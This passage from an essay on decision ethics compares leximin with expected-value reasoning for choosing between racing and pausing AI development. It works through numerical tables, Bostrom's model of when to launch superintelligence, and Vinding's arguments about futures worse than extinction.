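These verdicts form a cycle. The weights avoid it, because they give the ban 13.4, which puts it behind both racing and pausing.

How much priority would someone need to give bad outcomes to agree with leximin about Table 1? Suppose each rank has k times the weight of the next one up, so that the weights are k³, k², k and 1. The extinctions cancel out. Pausing wins when

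11k² + 40k + 70 > 10k² + 60k + 100,

which simplifies to k² > 20k + 30. The 1-point gain gets a weight of k², the 20-point loss gets a weight of k, and the 30-point loss gets a weight of 1. Solving the quadratic gives k > 10 + √130, or about 21.4. At that level, one point in the second-worst outcome counts as much as 458 points in the best one. In Table 2, k has to exceed 15 + √265, or about 31.3, before racing wins.

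These figures fall quickly as the gap widens. If stagnation in Table 1 were worth 15 instead of 11, k would have to exceed about 5.2, and if it were worth 20, 3. Many cautious people might accept a factor of 3, but it's hard to think of a reason to accept 21.4 that isn't also a reason to accept leximin.

### Whether the defences of leximin help

Neither racing nor pausing guarantees the tolerable minimum that Rawls's conditions require. If we set extinction aside, their worst outcomes are nearly equal, at 10 and 11.

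A defender might answer that stagnation is tolerable. People already live with the diseases and poverty that AI has not yet removed, and few would say that their lives are barely better than extinction. That seems right, but then stagnation should score higher than 11. Suppose it is worth 35. The gap in Table 1 grows to 25, and the exchange rate falls to 2. The weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 now also favour pausing, by 25.5 to 25. The case for pausing is more reasonable here because the gap is no longer small.

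Another defence is that good and bad prospects rise together, so a policy that protects people from the second-worst outcome will tend to improve the better outcomes too. More careful testing might do both, by making it harder for anyone to seize control of an AI system and making its benefits more reliable. But waiting also postpones the benefits, and some people will die before they arrive. Someone who relies on this defence needs evidence about the particular pause they have in mind. In Tables 1 and 2, the better outcomes get worse as the second-worst improves, but that is an assumption.

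The most serious defence is that a slight difference in lasting oppression is large in human terms. If 100 points separate extinction from the best future for 8 billion people, one point is worth as much as that whole difference for 80 million of them, which is not negligible. But by the same reasoning, the 50 points that pausing gives up in Table 1 are worth as much as the whole difference for 4 billion people. Restating points as numbers of people makes the gap sound larger, but it doesn't change the gap's size relative to what pausing gives up.

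A lower value for permanent oppression would change the exchange rate. With the same weights as before, racing still wins Table 1 by 22 to 18.3 if oppression is exactly as bad as extinction. If oppression is worse than extinction, it becomes racing's worst outcome and gets the largest weight, and pausing wins once its value falls below −9.25. So someone who believes that permanent oppression would be clearly worse than extinction has a good argument for pausing. That argument doesn't depend on leximin, because by then the difference between oppression and stagnation is more than 20 points.

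### Whether the two extinctions are equally bad

Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes only if extinction is exactly as bad under racing as under pausing. There are reasons to doubt that it is, some suggesting that extinction is worse under racing and others that it is worse under pausing.

Either of two differences between extinction after a race and extinction after a pause is enough to break the tie. A race might kill everyone within a few years, whereas a pause might be followed by extinction decades later. If 8 billion people live for 20 more years instead of one, they gain about 152 billion years of life, which makes the later extinction less bad. On the other hand, some utilitarians argue that extinction caused by AI need not end everything valuable, because the AI systems might be conscious and build a flourishing civilisation of their own. On that view, it might be better for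 AI to replace humanity than for a war or an engineered disease to leave nobody behind.

| Judgement about extinction | Leximin's choice in Table 1 | Leximin's choice in Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad under both policies | Pausing | Racing |
| Worse by 0.001 under racing | Pausing | Pausing |
| Worse by 0.001 under pausing | Racing | Racing |

If extinction is worse under racing by 0.001, leximin favors pausing in Table 1, despite a net loss of 49 points at the other three ranks. That is an exchange rate of 49,000 points lost for each point gained. If extinction is worse under pausing by 0.001, leximin favors racing in Table 2, at a rate of 69,000.

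The chooser could score every extinction as 0, whenever it happens and whatever comes after. That is a reasonable simplification, but it treats 152 billion years of human life as too small to matter. It would be odd to ignore a difference of that size at the worst rank and then let a single point settle the choice at the second-worst.

The verdict also depends on how many ways of going extinct the chooser lists. Suppose racing leads to extinction if a hastily built AI escapes control, and pausing leads to extinction if a secret project builds the same kind of AI without safeguards. In Table 2, leximin picks racing. Now suppose the chooser splits the escape into two cases, one during testing and one after release, and gives both the same values as before. Racing's list then begins 0, 0, 11 and pausing's begins 0, 10, so leximin picks pausing at the second rank. If the chooser splits the secret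 project into two cases instead, pausing's list begins with two zeros and leximin picks racing in both tables.

An analyst who has spent years cataloguing ways AI could escape control will tend to list more zeros for racing, while one who studies secret weapons programmes will tend to list more for pausing. Extinction preserves the tie only if it occurs in the same circumstance under both policies, as it would if neither policy could stop an asteroid strike. But most people who disagree about a pause think the policy affects the risk of extinction.

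### When one catastrophe is more likely

Leximin ignores probability, so it treats two equally bad outcomes as tied even when one is much more likely than the other. Suppose that each policy's other three outcomes are equally likely if humanity survives. In Table 1, these outcomes average about 56.7 for racing and 40.3 for pausing. If pausing carries a 10% risk of extinction, racing has the higher expected value as long as its own risk is below about 36%. In Table 2, these outcomes average about 30.3 for racing and 53.3 for pausing. If racing carries a 10% risk of extinction, pausing has the higher expected value as long as its own risk is below about 49%.

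Choosing between racing and pausing with these figures doesn't require precise probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as almost certain to kill everyone, so on their view racing's risk is far above 36% and pausing is the better choice even with the values in Table 1. Someone who puts both risks at a few per cent would choose racing. This disagreement about the risks is important, and it has almost nothing to do with the difference between 10 and 11.

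### Bostrom's timing model

In his paper, Bostrom weighs risks and benefits directly to work out when to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people are already dying of disease and old age.

The simplest version offers a choice between launching at once and never launching. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the probability of failure is x, launching increases life expectancy if

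(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If success adds only 20 years, it falls to about 33%.

On the same figures, leximin rejects launching however small the risk, even at one in a billion, because failure would leave people with 0 years and not launching gives them 40. Success would give them 1,400 years, a gain of 1,360 over not launching. That gain is 34 times the 40 years lost if the launch fails, so expected life years favour launching unless failure is more than 34 times as likely as success, which is the same 97% threshold expressed as odds.

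The 40 years are not a small gap, so leximin refuses to launch here because it ignores probability, not because it is hypersensitive. But its answer is still fragile. Bostrom stresses that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either. Suppose we add a remote possibility that some other catastrophe kills everyone unless superintelligence prevents it. Both lists then start with 0, and the next value is 1,400 for launching and 40 for not launching, so leximin switches to launching, however likely the launch is to fail.

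The fuller model allows a delay. While people wait, safety research lowers the risk of failure, but some of them die of ordinary causes. Let p₀ be the risk of failure now, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)).

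If this is zero or negative, they should launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays, among others.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
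| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 9.4 years. By then the risk has dropped to about 19%, and about 21% of the people alive at the start have died. The longest delays tend to come at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extremely high, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

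Small changes in the inputs have small effects. In this example, raising the starting risk from 50% to 51% lengthens the delay by about two months. If safety research achieves nothing, the answer does jump from launching immediately to never launching as the risk passes 97%. But at that point both options give people the same life expectancy, so choosing the wrong one near the threshold reduces life expectancy very little. Leximin, by contrast, can switch its choice in Table 1 even when racing is 50 points ahead at the higher ranks.

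Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off shortens the best delay. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch fails, and many of them can't wait long. This is compatible with the idea that priority for the worst favours caution, because that idea concerns the worst outcomes and Bostrom's weighting concerns the worst-off people.

Leximin gives opposite answers depending on whether we apply it to people or to outcomes. Suppose the worst-off person is 85 and has five years left, and the alternative to launching now is to launch in ten years. Launching now gives everyone an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, where x is the risk that it kills everyone, while waiting gives this person five. If we apply leximin to people's life expectancies, it favours launching now unless the risk is above about 99.6%. If we apply it to outcomes, and assume that an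 immediate launch could kill everyone but a later one could not, it favours waiting however small the risk. People who give priority to the worst off in this debate therefore need to say whether they mean people or outcomes.

The model leaves out future generations, which could change the answer completely. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they make extinction less likely. He also denies that the model supports any particular policy. A badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

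Bostrom tentatively suggests moving quickly until the technology is available and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most about safety once they can test the actual system. Neither this option nor Amodei's proposal fits neatly under racing or pausing. According to Ya Libnan, Amodei's proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Someone who compares only an all-out race with a complete halt may overlook a policy in between that is better than both.

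### Acting on a 51% chance

Some supporters of delay argue that even weak evidence should be enough, because a small reduction in the risk of extinction matters more than a few years' wait. Some opponents reply that weak evidence doesn't justify making delay the default. AI systems might have worse values than humans or better ones, and if we know almost nothing about their goals, acceleration is as reasonable a starting point as delay. These opponents warn against committing to a pause on the basis of a 51% chance that it would help and a 49% chance that it would do harm, since the next piece of evidence could reverse the balance and a government that followed it would keep changing course. They would rather decide by effects they can estimate with some confidence, such as those on people alive today, and they think these favour acceleration.

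This resembles the objection to leximin, except that the small quantity here is a difference in probability rather than value. Suppose a pause would gain 100 points if it helped and lose 100 if it did harm. At 51% to 49%, its expected value is 2 points, so a certain loss of more than 2 points from pausing would be reason enough not to pause. If the probabilities swap, the expected value becomes −2 and the choice changes, but choosing wrongly loses only 2 points in expectation. Unlike a strict follower of leximin, someone who weighs probabilities can therefore accept that the decision is close and say how many points they would give up to change course.

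The warning is less convincing if a helpful pause would gain much more than a harmful one would lose. If the gain were 1,000 points and the loss 100, a pause with a 51% chance of helping would have an expected gain of 461. People who want a pause often think the stakes are like this, because a government can lift a mistaken pause but nobody can reverse extinction. Bostrom disputes that a mistaken pause would be so easy to lift. A moratorium that begins as a short break might become a permanent ban, particularly if an international body enforced it everywhere and no country could continue developing AI.

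### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction may not be the worst outcome. Some researchers worry most about s-risks, the risks of futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. If such futures are possible, they rank below extinction, and leximin first compares the worst future that might follow from racing with the worst that might follow from pausing.

Vinding (2024) argues in *Thoughts on AI pause* that humans could create horrific futures even if they keep control of AI. Vinding therefore rejects the assumption, common in public arguments about a pause, that losing control would be bad and keeping it would be good. Vinding sees "a roughly equal moral urgency" in avoiding the worst outcomes of human-controlled and uncontrolled AI, and cites an estimate by Brian Tomasik, who also writes about reducing suffering, of a 52% chance that human-controlled advanced AI would lead to less expected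 suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but doubts that most realistic pauses would be clearly beneficial.

Critics object that Vinding asserts this equality without justifying it. They argue that a superintelligent AI, being far more powerful than humanity, could cause far more suffering, and that preventing this should come first. They favour a global moratorium, which would also give people time to reduce the risks that humans pose. Others worry that a pause would let more groups catch up, so that several rival AI systems might emerge at once and fight each other, with terrible consequences. Supporters of a moratorium answer that a proper one would make research on superintelligence taboo worldwide and would end only by global agreement. Sceptics ask what would stop a country from leaving, and supporters reply that the great powers could enforce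 the moratorium if they took part.

The critics are right that equality needs an argument, but the greater power of AI doesn't settle which future would be worse, because humans who controlled a superintelligent AI would have its power too. The outcome also depends on what those in control would want, and there is little evidence about that for either kind of future.

Even if people agreed that two outcomes were equally urgent, the outcomes might not be tied under leximin. Urgency depends on how likely an outcome is and how much anyone can do about it, as well as on how bad it is. A future that is ten times as bad as another and a tenth as likely might be equally urgent, but leximin ranks them only by badness. Tomasik's 52% is a level of confidence about which kind of future would contain less suffering. Someone could be almost evenly divided on that question and still believe that the answer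 makes an enormous difference, so the 52% doesn't establish a near tie in badness either.

Suppose we still had to put numbers on the two worst cases. Say the worst future under racing is controlled by AI and worth −1,000, and the worst under pausing is controlled by humans and worth −990. Leximin then picks pausing, but it would pick racing if the second number were −1,010. Guesses about such futures could easily be wrong by 100 points, so if the true gap were 10, they would rank the two futures hardly better than a coin toss. Racing might also end with humans in control of a horrific future, and pausing with AI in control of one. If both futures are possible under both policies, with the same values, the policies tie at the two lowest ranks and the comparison again depends on extinction.

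Vinding responds by looking beyond the choice between racing and pausing. Research on preventing the worst kinds of AI failure, and efforts to persuade more people to care about preventing extreme suffering, might do more good than a campaign for a pause. This work could be useful under either policy, and people can start it without first deciding which of the two worst futures is slightly worse.
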